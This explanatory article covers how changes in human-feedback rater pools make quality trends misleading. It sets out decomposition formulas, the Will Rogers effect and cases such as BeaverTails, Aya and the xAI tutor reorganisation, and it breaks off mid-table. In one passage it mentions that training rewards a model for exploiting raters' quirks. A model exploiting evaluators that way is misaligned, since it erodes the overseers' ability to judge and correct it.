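# How changes in the rater pool distort measured trends in human feedback quality

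## How human feedback quality is measured over time

In artificial intelligence, human feedback means people's judgments of what a model produces. Companies that build chatbots and similar systems pay raters to compare answers, score them, write better ones or provoke bad ones, then use the results to train and test the model. Raters are also called labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or tutors. The raters working on a task in a given period form its rater pool.

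Developers that buy ratings in bulk usually track quality with a pool average, which is the mean quality score of everyone who worked that month, weighted equally or by how much work each rater did. This average rises when raters get better at the job, but it also rises when a few weak raters leave, even if nobody who stayed has improved. A rise that comes only from departures is a composition effect, and it looks the same as learning on a chart of the average.

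### What raters do

Most rating work is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant way to fine-tune a language model on human preferences. Initial training only teaches a model to continue text, including the harmful and biased text in its training data. RLHF then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer.

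*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. First, raters wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these answers. Next, raters ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A developer can keep repeating the last two steps, each time collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers.

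The reward model assigns each answer a number, $r$. Training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two answers reflects the odds that a rater will prefer one of them:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Raters should pick answer A half the time if the reward model scores A and B equally, and about 73% of the time if it scores A one point higher. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can put dozens of wrong pairs into the training data. They used only about 40 contractors, so each arrival or departure could noticeably change the average.

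In red teaming, raters talk to the model and try to draw out something harmful so that the developer can find the weakness and train against it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had raters use the same two-answer screen to choose the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when red teaming.

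### The main measures and what each needs

The simplest check is accuracy on gold items, which are tasks with a known and undisputed answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary ones. Developers also use such items as an entrance test. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, 50 candidates judged ten pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart. They had to get at least nine right, and the researchers took on 16 of them. Such a test catches inattentive raters but is much less useful for measuring how well people judge hard cases, which are a large part of the job. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) noted that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs were similar, and that much of the training came from similar pairs.

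Where no answer key exists, developers fall back on the agreement rate, the share of tasks on which a rater's answer matches somebody else's. If the somebody else is another rater, the measure needs overlap, and overlap costs money because the developer pays twice for one judgment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, gave most comparisons to a single rater and drew only 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared set. Their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. That sounds higher than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, one of the agreement statistics that Coyne lists, takes chance out:

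$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that guessing would give. With 72% observed and 50% expected, kappa is 0.44.

Agreement is also a questionable measure of quality in some projects. Coyne points out that if a developer wants raters to represent the public's varied views, their disagreement is part of the result. A less carefully chosen group can also have a higher agreement rate. The InstructGPT raters, who had passed a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to different groups' preferences, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If OpenAI had replaced the screened group with the unscreened one halfway through, measured agreement could have risen by almost five points, even though no individual rater had changed and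 the new raters had not been screened.

A developer can also compare raters with its own researchers. This takes researchers' time and assumes that they are right, or at least that the developer wants to reproduce their taste. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the set of comparisons that researchers had labelled most heavily. On the same set, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, though they reached about 95% in cases they had discussed. A score in the seventies may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the rater. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. For the training data as a whole, with each rater weighted by volume, it was estimated at 73%. Both 77% and 73%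 are fair summaries of agreement between raters and researchers in this project, so a developer that reported the first in spring and the second in autumn would show a decline that had not happened.

Developers measure red teaming by counting successful attacks and dividing by the number of attempts or by the hours worked. Meta used the hourly rate for its Llama 2 models. Both rates require someone to decide whether an attack worked, and the per-attempt rate also requires a rule for where one attempt ends and the next begins. The choice of rate matters because raters respond to how they are paid. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that some crowdworkers at Anthropic reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another with a different starting letter each time. This let them complete more tasks quickly and earn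 more.

Suppose one attacker pastes 40 templated prompts an hour and succeeds with 4 of them, while another writes 5 careful prompts an hour and succeeds with 2. If the second attacker replaces the first, the success rate per attempt rises from 10% to 40%, but successes per hour fall from 4 to 2. The unchanged model will seem easier to break when measured per attempt and harder when measured per hour.

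None of these scores directly measures how useful the feedback is for training. When Stiennon and colleagues excluded the raters with lower agreement, their reward model did not improve.

### Why developers watch the trend

One reason to measure feedback quality over time is to hold vendors to a standard. The clearest published case is *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset from researchers at Peking University. They bought their ratings from AIJet Data, sampled at least 10% of every batch, and accepted the batch only if their own answers matched the raters' at least 90% of the time. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

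This is a real trend in rating quality, but its cause is harder to establish. The researchers attribute much of it to a redesign of the task. Raters at first judged safety and ranked the answers in one pass, but later worked through 14 specific kinds of harm before ranking. The redesign increased agreement by about 15%. If that means percentage points, it accounts for more than half of the total rise of roughly 25 points. The rest could come from practice, feedback from the researchers, or a change in who was rating, and a single figure per batch cannot separate these. The low starting point is also surprising, because the 70 raters, chosen from about 200 candidates, had each scored at least 90% on an entrance test against the researchers' own answers. Either the live tasks were much harder than the test or some raters had passed by luck.

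Developers also use the scores to decide whom to keep and whom to check more closely. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters the cases on which they disagreed, worked out how confident each rater had to be for researchers to agree with their judgments 80% of the time, and fired the lowest performers. Bai and colleagues instead picked raters by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and measured agreement only afterwards. Raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

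Microsoft's search engine, Bing, computes some of its daily quality metrics from raters' labels. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes one such metric that normally varied by about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, then fell by close to 1.5 points almost overnight. The team knew of no change to the search engine. The drop came from a few days of labels, mostly by raters in a small number of countries, and disappeared when the team collected new labels. Their best guess was that a religious festival had left some raters tired or hungry. They also found that scores given at 2 p.m. local time were almost 2 points above average. This could have been a composition effect, with more generous raters working in the afternoon, but time of day still mattered in a statistical model that allowed for each rater's own level.

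Trends in rating quality also matter for safety, because RLHF works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that becomes harder as models grow more capable and persuasive. Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, an error they could have caught by clicking. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting their quirks. If a developer's raters continue to agree with its experts across successive models, that is some evidence that human oversight is keeping up with the models.

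What a stable match rate shows depends on who the raters were. Suppose the rate holds at 75% for two years while the developer replaces generalists with specialists, as xAI set out to do with its tutors in 2025. The ratings are as good as they were, but that doesn't show that the people who could supervise the old model can supervise the new one. The generalists may have fallen well behind, and the hiring would hide it. This composition effect is often acceptable to a vendor manager, but anyone arguing that human judgment scales with AI has to account for it.

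### Pools turn over

These problems matter because rater pools can change, as happened in at least one large project. Aya was a year-long effort, led by the research community of the AI company Cohere, in which volunteers wrote and edited training examples in many languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) lists changes in the annotator pool as one of two main obstacles to consistent quality. Of 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, only a small fraction took part for the whole project. The average annotator was active for 1.3 sessions and contributed on five days. Annotators tended to be most active just after joining, although a subgroup contributed steadily for long periods.

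The work was also unevenly spread. In 12 of the 65 languages, the five most active annotators supplied every example, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. One contributor, who misunderstood the format, made 3,684 submissions across three languages, pasting in a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. That person is one of about 3,000 users if every rater counts equally, but their submissions equal nearly 2% of the final dataset by volume.

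Halfway through the project, the Aya team added a quality score to its public leaderboard, based on ratings by fellow annotators. Submissions then grew noticeably longer, which was one of the team's requests. The score may well have changed how people wrote. But annotators came and went so quickly that many who wrote after the change had probably not written before it, so an average over all submissions mixes changes in how people wrote with changes in who was writing.

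Aya relied on volunteers, who can leave freely, and paid pools may be steadier. The BeaverTails raters, for example, worked full time on a fixed weekday schedule. But much paid rating is gig work on a very large scale. Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). It advertises a network of more than five million experts, over 150 for each one paid on a given day. These numbers don't measure turnover, but they show how easily such a firm could refill a pool with new raters. One OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which cites the news site 404 Media. Some of these contractors have been dropped for letting AI do the rating.

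Sometimes a whole workforce leaves at once. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that the annotation firm Sama was winding down. The mix of raters can also shift without anyone leaving, because the supply of tasks is irregular. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. When only some raters receive tasks, an average weighted by volume shifts toward those raters.

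### What developers publish

Most papers report rater agreement without showing how it changed over time. The InstructGPT paper gives one agreement figure for each group of raters, and Bai and colleagues give a single overall figure. The BeaverTails paper reports a starting range and a final range, but does not break either down by rater.

Stiennon and colleagues came closest to watching for change over time. They worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in raters' criteria as new people joined and existing raters gained experience. To check for it, they included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The preference stayed "relatively constant, within noise". The check is sensible and takes little effort, but they reported the result only in that phrase, without the numbers. The average for the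 whole pool could also have stayed constant if experienced raters had drifted in one direction and newcomers had offset them.

None of these papers tracks individual raters' quality from month to month. Secrecy about raters is also widespread. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025), the second round of a Stanford project that has scored major AI developers on their disclosures since 2023, found that nearly all of them remained opaque about data labor. Coyne surveyed landmark RLHF papers and found that developers often only partly justify how they select and check raters, or don't justify it at all.

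Much of the evidence on changing pools therefore has to come from crowdsourcing and forecasting tournaments. Crowdsourcing platforms log which worker did which task and when. Tournaments record each person's predictions and score them once the event has happened, so every forecaster builds up a long record much like a rater's record on gold items. The arithmetic of a changing pool is the same in these settings as in an AI company, but the size of the effects may differ. A physician paid by the hour to compare medical answers and an anonymous worker paid pennies to tag photographs will stay for different lengths of time and leave for different reasons.

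## What a change in the pool average is made of

Suppose a pool's average score on gold items rises from 82.5% in one quarter to 83.9% in the next. For this to show that the raters improved, the pool must have had the same raters, tasks and scoring standard in both quarters.

A composition effect is a change in the pool average caused by raters joining or leaving, or by some raters taking on a larger share of the work.

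The pool average can change because the tasks become easier or harder. This happens easily in RLHF, because raters judge a model that the developer keeps retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the unusual outputs of a newly trained model among the common sources of error in preference data. If the mix of tasks changes along with the mix of raters, the pool average can move in the opposite direction from the average of every subgroup, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

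The pool average can change because the developer changes how it scores answers. It may correct the answer key for its gold items, rewrite its guidelines or replace the researcher whose answers count as right. Preference work is especially vulnerable to such changes because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, it has no true labels, and the people whose answers are used instead can change their minds.

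A developer can calculate how much of a change in the pool average came from turnover, because it has records of who worked in each quarter, how much they did and how they scored. It may never know exactly how much harder its tasks became.

### Splitting the change into parts

Any pool average is a weighted sum. If rater $i$ has score $q_{it}$ and weight $w_{it}$ in period $t$, the average is

$$Q_t = \sum_i w_{it}\, q_{it}, \qquad \sum_i w_{it} = 1$$

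Each rater in a pool of 100 has a weight of 0.01 in a per-rater average, but a rater who does 3% of the tasks has a weight of 0.03 in a per-task average.

The standard way to split a change in such a sum comes from demography. A town of retirees has a higher death rate than a town of students, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for separating the two causes, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out in modern notation. Applied to a rater pool divided into groups, such as languages or vendors, it reads

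$$\Delta Q = \sum_k \bar{s}_k\, \Delta q_k + \sum_k \bar{q}_k\, \Delta s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is group $k$'s share of the pool, $q_k$ is its average score, $\Delta$ is the change between the two periods, and a bar marks the mean of the two periods. The first sum is the part of the change that comes from scores within groups, and the second is the part that comes from the mix of groups. Kitagawa also gave a version with a third part, for the interaction between the two changes.

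Oaxaca and Sierminska note that the method needs only each group's size and rate, which helps when individual records can't be shared for privacy reasons. A developer could therefore use it even if a vendor didn't share individual scores. However, each group's average also depends on which raters are in the group. If a vendor replaces half of its Spanish-speaking raters with better ones, the method counts the gain as an improvement within that group, even though no individual rater improved.

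To isolate within-rater change, the developer has to treat each rater as a separate group. Raters who left or joined between the two periods then form groups with scores in only one period.

Economists face the same difficulty with factories. An industry's productivity is a weighted average over its plants, which open, close, grow and shrink. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, modified an earlier formula by Baily, Hulten and Campbell to deal with this. The derivation starts from the fact that the weights sum to one in each period. Subtracting the same reference score $R$ from everyone therefore lowers both averages equally and leaves the change as it was:

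$$\Delta Q = \sum_i w_{i2}(q_{i2} - R) - \sum_i w_{i1}(q_{i1} - R)$$

Joiners appear only in the first sum and leavers only in the second. Stayers appear in both. Multiplying out the stayers' terms, and using the old pool average $Q_1$ as the reference, gives five parts:

$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{stayers}} w_{i1}\Delta q_i}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{stayers}} \Delta w_i (q_{i1} - Q_1)}_{\text{work shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{stayers}} \Delta w_i \Delta q_i}_{\text{cross}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{joiners}} w_{i2}(q_{i2} - Q_1)}_{\text{entry}} - \underbrace{\sum_{\text{leavers}} w_{i1}(q_{i1} - Q_1)}_{\text{exit}}$$

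The within part is the change that would have occurred if every rater who stayed had kept the same weight and nobody had joined or left. The work shift is positive when work moves toward raters who were above average. Entry is positive when new raters were above the old average, and exit, including its minus sign, is positive when the raters who left were below it.

The cross part is harder to classify because it arises only when a rater's score and share of the work both change. Suppose a rater who does 1% of the work improves by 10 points and moves up to 2%. The improvement adds 0.1 points to the pool average at the old workload, and the cross part adds another 0.1 because the improvement also applies to the extra 1% of the work.

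### A rising average with declining raters

The rise from 82.5% to 83.9% could have come from the following pool, in which every rater does the same amount of work.

| Raters | Number, quarter 1 | Score, quarter 1 | Number, quarter 2 | Score, quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 95% | 20 | 93% |
| Middling | 50 | 85% | 50 | 83% |
| Weak | 30 | 70% | 10 | 68% |
| Joiners | – | – | 20 | 85% |
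| Whole pool | 100 | 82.5% | 100 | 83.9% |

Between the quarters, the developer removed 20 of the weak raters and hired 20 people who scored 85%. The other 80 raters stayed, and each one's score fell by two points.

Each stayer has a weight of 0.01, so the within part is 80 × 0.01 × (−2), or −1.6 points. The work shift and cross parts are zero because no stayer's weight changed. The joiners make up a fifth of the new pool and scored 2.5 points above the old average, which adds 0.5. The leavers made up a fifth of the old pool and scored 12.5 points below its average, so their departure adds 2.5. The total is −1.6 + 0.5 + 2.5 = +1.4. The pool average rose because turnover added 3 points, even though every stayer's score fell.

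The split does not explain why the scores of raters who stayed declined. Harder tasks or a stricter answer key would also lower these raters' scores, and that drop would be counted in the within-rater part. An equal drop among strong, middling and weak raters would make explanations such as boredom less likely than a change in the tasks or the key, but it wouldn't rule them out.

Individual accuracy can also change without any change in skill. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images in sequence for the public dataset CIFAR-10H. They averaged 94.9% accuracy, but some people's accuracy changed considerably within a single session. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, so their score would have been much higher if the session had ended at 100 images. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect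 for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for preference labels, between stable differences among raters and variation within a rater caused by working conditions. If a developer shortens its shifts, the same raters may produce better labels, but they haven't necessarily learned anything.

### The split depends on the reference

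Foster and colleagues also used a version, close to one by Griliches and Regev, that replaces the old pool average as the reference with the mean of the old and new averages. It multiplies each stayer's change in score by the mean of that person's old and new weights. This splits the cross part between the within part and the work shift, so it is no longer a separate term.

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, proposed comparing joiners and leavers with the stayers of the same period:

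$$\Delta Q = (Q_{S2} - Q_{S1}) + W_{J2}(Q_{J2} - Q_{S2}) + W_{L1}(Q_{S1} - Q_{L1})$$

Here $Q_S$, $Q_J$ and $Q_L$ are the average scores of stayers, joiners and leavers, and $W_J$ and $W_L$ are the total weights of joiners and leavers. In the example, the stayers averaged 85.625% in the first quarter and 83.625% in the second. The three references give these results, in percentage points:

| Reference | Stayers | Entry | Exit | Total |
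|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old average (82.5%) | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Mean of both averages (83.2%) | −1.6 | +0.36 | +2.64 | +1.4 |
| Stayers' average in the same quarter | −2.0 | +0.275 | +3.125 | +1.4 |

All of these are correct. The stayers' average fell by 2.0, and because they made up four fifths of the pool, their decline lowered the pool average by 1.6.

The choice of baseline can also change the sign of a part. Suppose the joiners had scored 83% instead of 85%. Entry would then be +0.1 points against the old average, zero against the mean of the old and new averages, and −0.125 points against the stayers. A recruiter could claim that the new hires raised quality, and a team leader that they lowered it, using the same records.

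Melitz and Polanec found a much larger reversal in Slovenian manufacturing, where labor productivity rose by about 50 log points between 1995 and 2000. (A log point is close to a percentage point for small changes.) The estimated contribution of new firms was +9.9 points when they were compared with the old average, +4.1 when compared with the mean of the old and new averages, and −2.3 when compared with surviving firms. The new firms were more productive than the 1995 average but less productive than the survivors were by 2000. Over the first year alone, the three estimates were fairly close, between −2.2 and −2.9.

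The length of the period matters partly because turnover accumulates. In the US manufacturing data that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that closed within one year accounted for 2% of starting employment, while plants that closed within ten years accounted for 28%. Rater pools can turn over far faster than factories, so the choice of reference may matter a great deal to a developer comparing this December with last December.

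The stayers' average is the best choice for judging whether raters are improving. Melitz and Polanec support it with a case in which every firm grows at the same rate and new firms are identical to old ones. In a rater pool, the equivalent is everyone improving by 5 points while the developer replaces a fifth of the pool with people who score exactly as the stayers now do. Turnover makes no difference to the pool average here, and the stayers' method reflects this by attributing all 5 points to the stayers and none to entry. The old-average method attributes 4 points to the stayers and 1 to entry.

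Melitz and Polanec describe the stayers' change as the change in the average that would have occurred without entry and exit. This is true as arithmetic, but in a real pool, departures can affect the raters who remain. For example, the stayers' scores may fall if the developer gives them the leavers' hardest tasks.

The mean of both averages is less sensitive to errors in the records. Take a red-teaming pool that measures successes per hour and weights each person by hours worked. If the time tracker overstates someone's hours in one quarter, that person's success rate looks too low and their weight too high. Such errors create a false link between changes in score and changes in weight, and averaging the weights over both periods reduces it. Foster and colleagues still preferred the old-average version, because the mean version mixes some of the shift in work into the within part. In their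 data, changes within plants explained 48% of US manufacturing's growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs) from 1977 to 1987 with the old average, and 65% with the mean.

Averaging the old and new scores can also hide the fact that they give different estimates of the effect of a change in the pool. Suppose coders grow from 20% to 50% of a pool and writers make up the rest. In the first period, coders score 84% and writers 80%. The tasks then change, and in the second period coders score 80% and writers 84%. The pool average rises from 80.8% to 82%. The shift toward coders added 1.2 points at the old scores but subtracted 1.2 at the new ones. Kitagawa's formula uses the mean of the old and new scores, so it puts the effect of the shift at zero.

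Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method that includes Kitagawa's as a special case. They split the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a part due to everything else, using 139 subsets of the data. Changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with a linear model and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report both directions, which adds only one line to a developer's table.

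### Averages per rater and per task

In the example so far, every rater did the same number of tasks. Now suppose the people and scores are as before, and each rater does 100 tasks in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the 20 strong raters do 50 each, the 10 remaining weak raters do 200 each, and everyone else still does 100. The average per rater still rises from 82.5% to 83.9%, but the average per task falls from 82.5% to 81.4%.

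A formula by the economists Olley and Pakes, which Foster and colleagues also used, connects the two averages within a single period:

$$Q_t = \bar{q}_t + \sum_i (w_{it} - \bar{w}_t)(q_{it} - \bar{q}_t)$$

In this formula, a bar marks the plain mean over raters, and $Q_t$ is the average over tasks. The sum is positive when better raters do more of the work. It was zero in the first quarter, when all raters had the same workload, and −2.5 points in the second, the whole gap between 83.9% and 81.4%. In the five-part formula, the same −2.5 points appear as a shift in work among the raters who stayed.

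Paying raters by the task could easily produce this pattern, because quick, careless raters can earn more by doing more tasks, while careful ones may leave early or take other work. Where a few people do most of the work, as in some of Aya's languages, a change in one person's hours can also shift the per-task average.

The split also depends on the weights. Foster and colleagues measured the growth in output per hour in US manufacturing with two sets of weights, using the old average as the reference both times. Changes within plants explained 45% of the growth when they weighted plants by output and 77% when they weighted them by hours worked, although total growth was fairly similar, at 25.6% and 21.3%. Two teams at the same company could disagree just as much about whether their raters were improving if one weighted raters by hours and the other by accepted tasks.

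*Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) combines these methods. It first uses Kitagawa's method to separate changes in the mix of worker types from changes in average log wages within each type, then applies the Olley–Pakes formula to the averages within types. A developer could apply the first step to languages and the second to the raters within each language, to learn whether its Hindi scores fell because the typical Hindi rater got worse or because the weaker ones took on more tasks.

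### The buyer's objection

A buyer of ratings might reply that none of this matters, because they are paying for data, and a vendor that improves the data by replacing weak raters has done its job.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished two kinds of study in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). An enumerative study describes a particular batch of material, such as a shipload of ore, so that someone can decide what to pay for it. An analytic study guides changes to the process that produced the material, to improve what comes next. Testing the whole shipload settles its value, subject to the limits of the test, but even a complete inspection of last week's product doesn't settle how to change the process.

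How good this month's data is and whether to accept it at the agreed price are enumerative questions. The buyer can answer them from the pool average without splitting it, provided that the gold items resemble the ordinary tasks and the average is taken per task rather than per rater. In the last example, a vendor could truthfully report that its average rater had improved to 83.9% while delivering a batch that was 81.4% accurate.

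Whether raters are learning and whether their training works are both analytic questions. Suppose the developer had put all 80 stayers through a course between the two quarters. The 1.4-point rise in the pool average would make the course look successful, even though everyone who took it now scores lower. The stayers' decline wouldn't prove that the course failed, because the course may have prevented a bigger fall if the tasks became harder. To find out, the developer would need to compare the stayers with similar raters who didn't take the course.

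The pool average also can't reliably show whether the model's answers are becoming too hard for people to judge, because hiring specialists can keep the average up. To detect this, a developer has to track the same raters' accuracy as the model advances, using gold items that get harder along with the model's answers. A fixed set of old items would show only whether the raters can still judge the older, easier answers.

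Deming also observed that a mean stays the same if any two observations trade places. The pool average is 83.9% no matter which rater has which score, so even a more precise average won't show who improved. To find that out, the developer has to keep the individual records.

Even a buyer who cares only about the data has a reason to look at the stayers' scores, because the buyer will usually want more data next quarter. Suppose everyone who stays, including recent joiners, continues to lose two points a quarter. In the third quarter, the developer replaces the last 10 weak raters with people who score 85%, and the average per rater slips only to 83.8%. In the fourth, no weak raters are left to replace, so the average falls to 81.8%, below where it began. The stayers' scores would have shown the decline from the second quarter.

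## Moving raters between tiers

Hiring more experts can raise the average score of the whole pool, so a developer can instead report a separate average for each tier, such as generalists and experts. But moving a rater from one tier to the other can raise both averages, or lower both, even though the pool still has the same people with the same scores.

Statisticians call this the Will Rogers effect, after a joke attributed to the American comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California during the Great Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. This would happen if the migrants were less intelligent than the average Oklahoman but more intelligent than the average Californian.

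### When both averages move the same way

Suppose a rater with score $x$ leaves a tier of $n$ raters whose mean is $A$, and joins a tier of $m$ raters whose mean is $B$. The new means are

$$A' = \frac{nA - x}{n-1} = A + \frac{A - x}{n-1}, \qquad B' = \frac{mB + x}{m+1} = B + \frac{x - B}{m+1}$$

The move raises the average of the tier the rater leaves only if $x$ is below $A$, and raises the average of the tier the rater joins only if $x$ is above $B$. Both averages rise exactly when $B < x < A$, and both fall exactly when $A < x < B$. If $x$ is above both averages or below both, one average rises and the other falls. The pool average can't change, because the move doesn't change the sum of the scores or the number of raters.

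Here is a pool of five raters in which the developer demotes one, and another pool of five in which it promotes one:

| | Experts | Expert mean | Standard raters | Standard mean | Pool mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demotion | 88, 96, 98 | 94 | 70, 80 | 75 | 86.4 |
| After the 88 moves down | 96, 98 | 97 | 70, 80, 88 | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| Before the promotion | 94, 98 | 96 | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 86.4 |
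| After the 90 moves up | 90, 94, 98 | 94 | 70, 80 | 75 | 86.4 |

Both decisions are sensible. The developer demoted its weakest expert, who was still better than any standard rater, and promoted its best standard rater, who was not yet as good as the existing experts. But both tier averages tend to rise when a team tightens its expert tier and fall when it expands that tier by promotion.

Averaging the two tiers with equal weight doesn't remove the distortion. In the demotion example, the mean of the two tier averages rises from 84.5 to 88.2, although the pool average stays at 86.4. Weighting each tier by its number of raters gives the correct pool average. The same results hold for per-task averages when each rater is weighted by task volume, provided that the rater who moves does as much work after the move as before.

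The size of the effect depends on the share of the tier that moves. In a tier of 300 experts averaging 94, demoting one who scores 88 raises the average by 0.02 points. Demoting 100 experts with that score raises it by 3 points, as in the small example.

### Evidence from cancer staging

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Doctors sort cancer patients into stages by how far the disease has spread, and hospitals report survival for each stage. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated at the same institutions in 1953–1964 and in 1977. The 1977 patients had higher six-month survival, both overall and within each of the three main stages, which looked like progress in treatment.

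However, the later patients had also received many new kinds of scan, which revealed silent metastases (secondary tumours without symptoms) that doctors would once have missed. These findings moved patients from a good stage to a bad one. These patients had a worse outlook than the others in the good stage but a better one than the others in the bad stage, so survival rose in both.

Feinstein and colleagues also staged 131 patients twice, with the old information and with the new. Oke and Fanshawe, in *Cancer statistics*, give the results:

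| Stage with old information | Stage with new information | Patients | Alive after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | I–II | 42 | 84% |
| I–II | III | 25 | 56% |
| III | III | 64 | 36% |

With the old information, stages I–II included the first two rows and had a six-month survival rate of about 74%. (Oke and Fanshawe give 76%, which doesn't match their own figures for the two rows.) With the new information, stages I–II included only the first row, and their survival rate rose to 84%. The rate in stage III also rose, from 36% to 42%. Overall survival stayed at about 55%, because both systems classified the same 131 people.

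Stage migration can't explain why survival also rose in the 1977 group as a whole. Feinstein and colleagues pointed instead to a "zero-time shift", a change in the point from which survival is counted. If doctors find a disease earlier, patients live longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same day they would have anyway. A developer could create a similar shift by no longer counting each new rater's first week of work. This would raise the average for the whole pool if raters make more mistakes in their first week.

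Feinstein and colleagues then grouped the patients by their symptoms, which new scans couldn't alter, and the two cohorts had similar six-month survival. This is good evidence that the apparent progress came from changes in diagnosis, though a treatment that helped only patients who lived longer than six months would not have shown up.

Adding stages makes the problem worse, because patients have more boundaries to cross. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) summarizes a 1990 study in which Feinstein's group restaged lung cancer patients under two systems. 15% of patients changed stage under the three-stage system and 25% under the five-stage system. Survival rose in every stage under both systems, by 1 to 8 points. A developer that replaces two broad tiers with five narrow ones should expect more of its raters to change tier at each review.

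### The reorganisation at xAI

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reorganised the tutors who train its chatbot, Grok. Parashuraman (2025), in *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports*, put the first round of layoffs at 500 workers or more. xAI told staff by email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It announced at the same time that it would make its specialist team ten times larger.

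The cut appears to have removed about a third of the team, as membership of the company's Slack fell from more than 1,500 to around 1,000 that day. According to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*, xAI planned to move the remaining tutors into specialties ranging from finance and science to safety and memes. Workers had less than 24 hours to take subject tests to help determine their new roles, and the layoffs began on the day the tests were due. More than a hundred others lost their jobs the following Monday, many of them apparently on international contracts through outside agencies.

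xAI went on to recruit more specialists, and in March 2026 Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) described job postings for bankers, traders and credit analysts. By early June, xAI had paused hiring specialists, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team included "hundreds of experts". None of these reports gives the number of specialists xAI started with, so it is unclear whether this was anywhere near a tenfold increase.

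After such a reorganisation, neither tier's average can be compared with its earlier values. The specialist average now includes former generalists and new recruits, and the generalist average covers only the few generalists who remain. Specialties such as memes may have no earlier average. The whole team's average isn't comparable either, because hundreds of people left.

xAI has published no quality scores for its tutors, so the direction of any change is unknown. The following invented numbers for a team of the same size show how confusing the averages could be:

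| Group | Raters | Score | Tier before | Tier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original specialists | 200 | 90% | Specialist | Specialist |
| Generalists who move | 700 | 82% | Generalist | Specialist |
| Generalists who stay | 100 | 76% | Generalist | Generalist |
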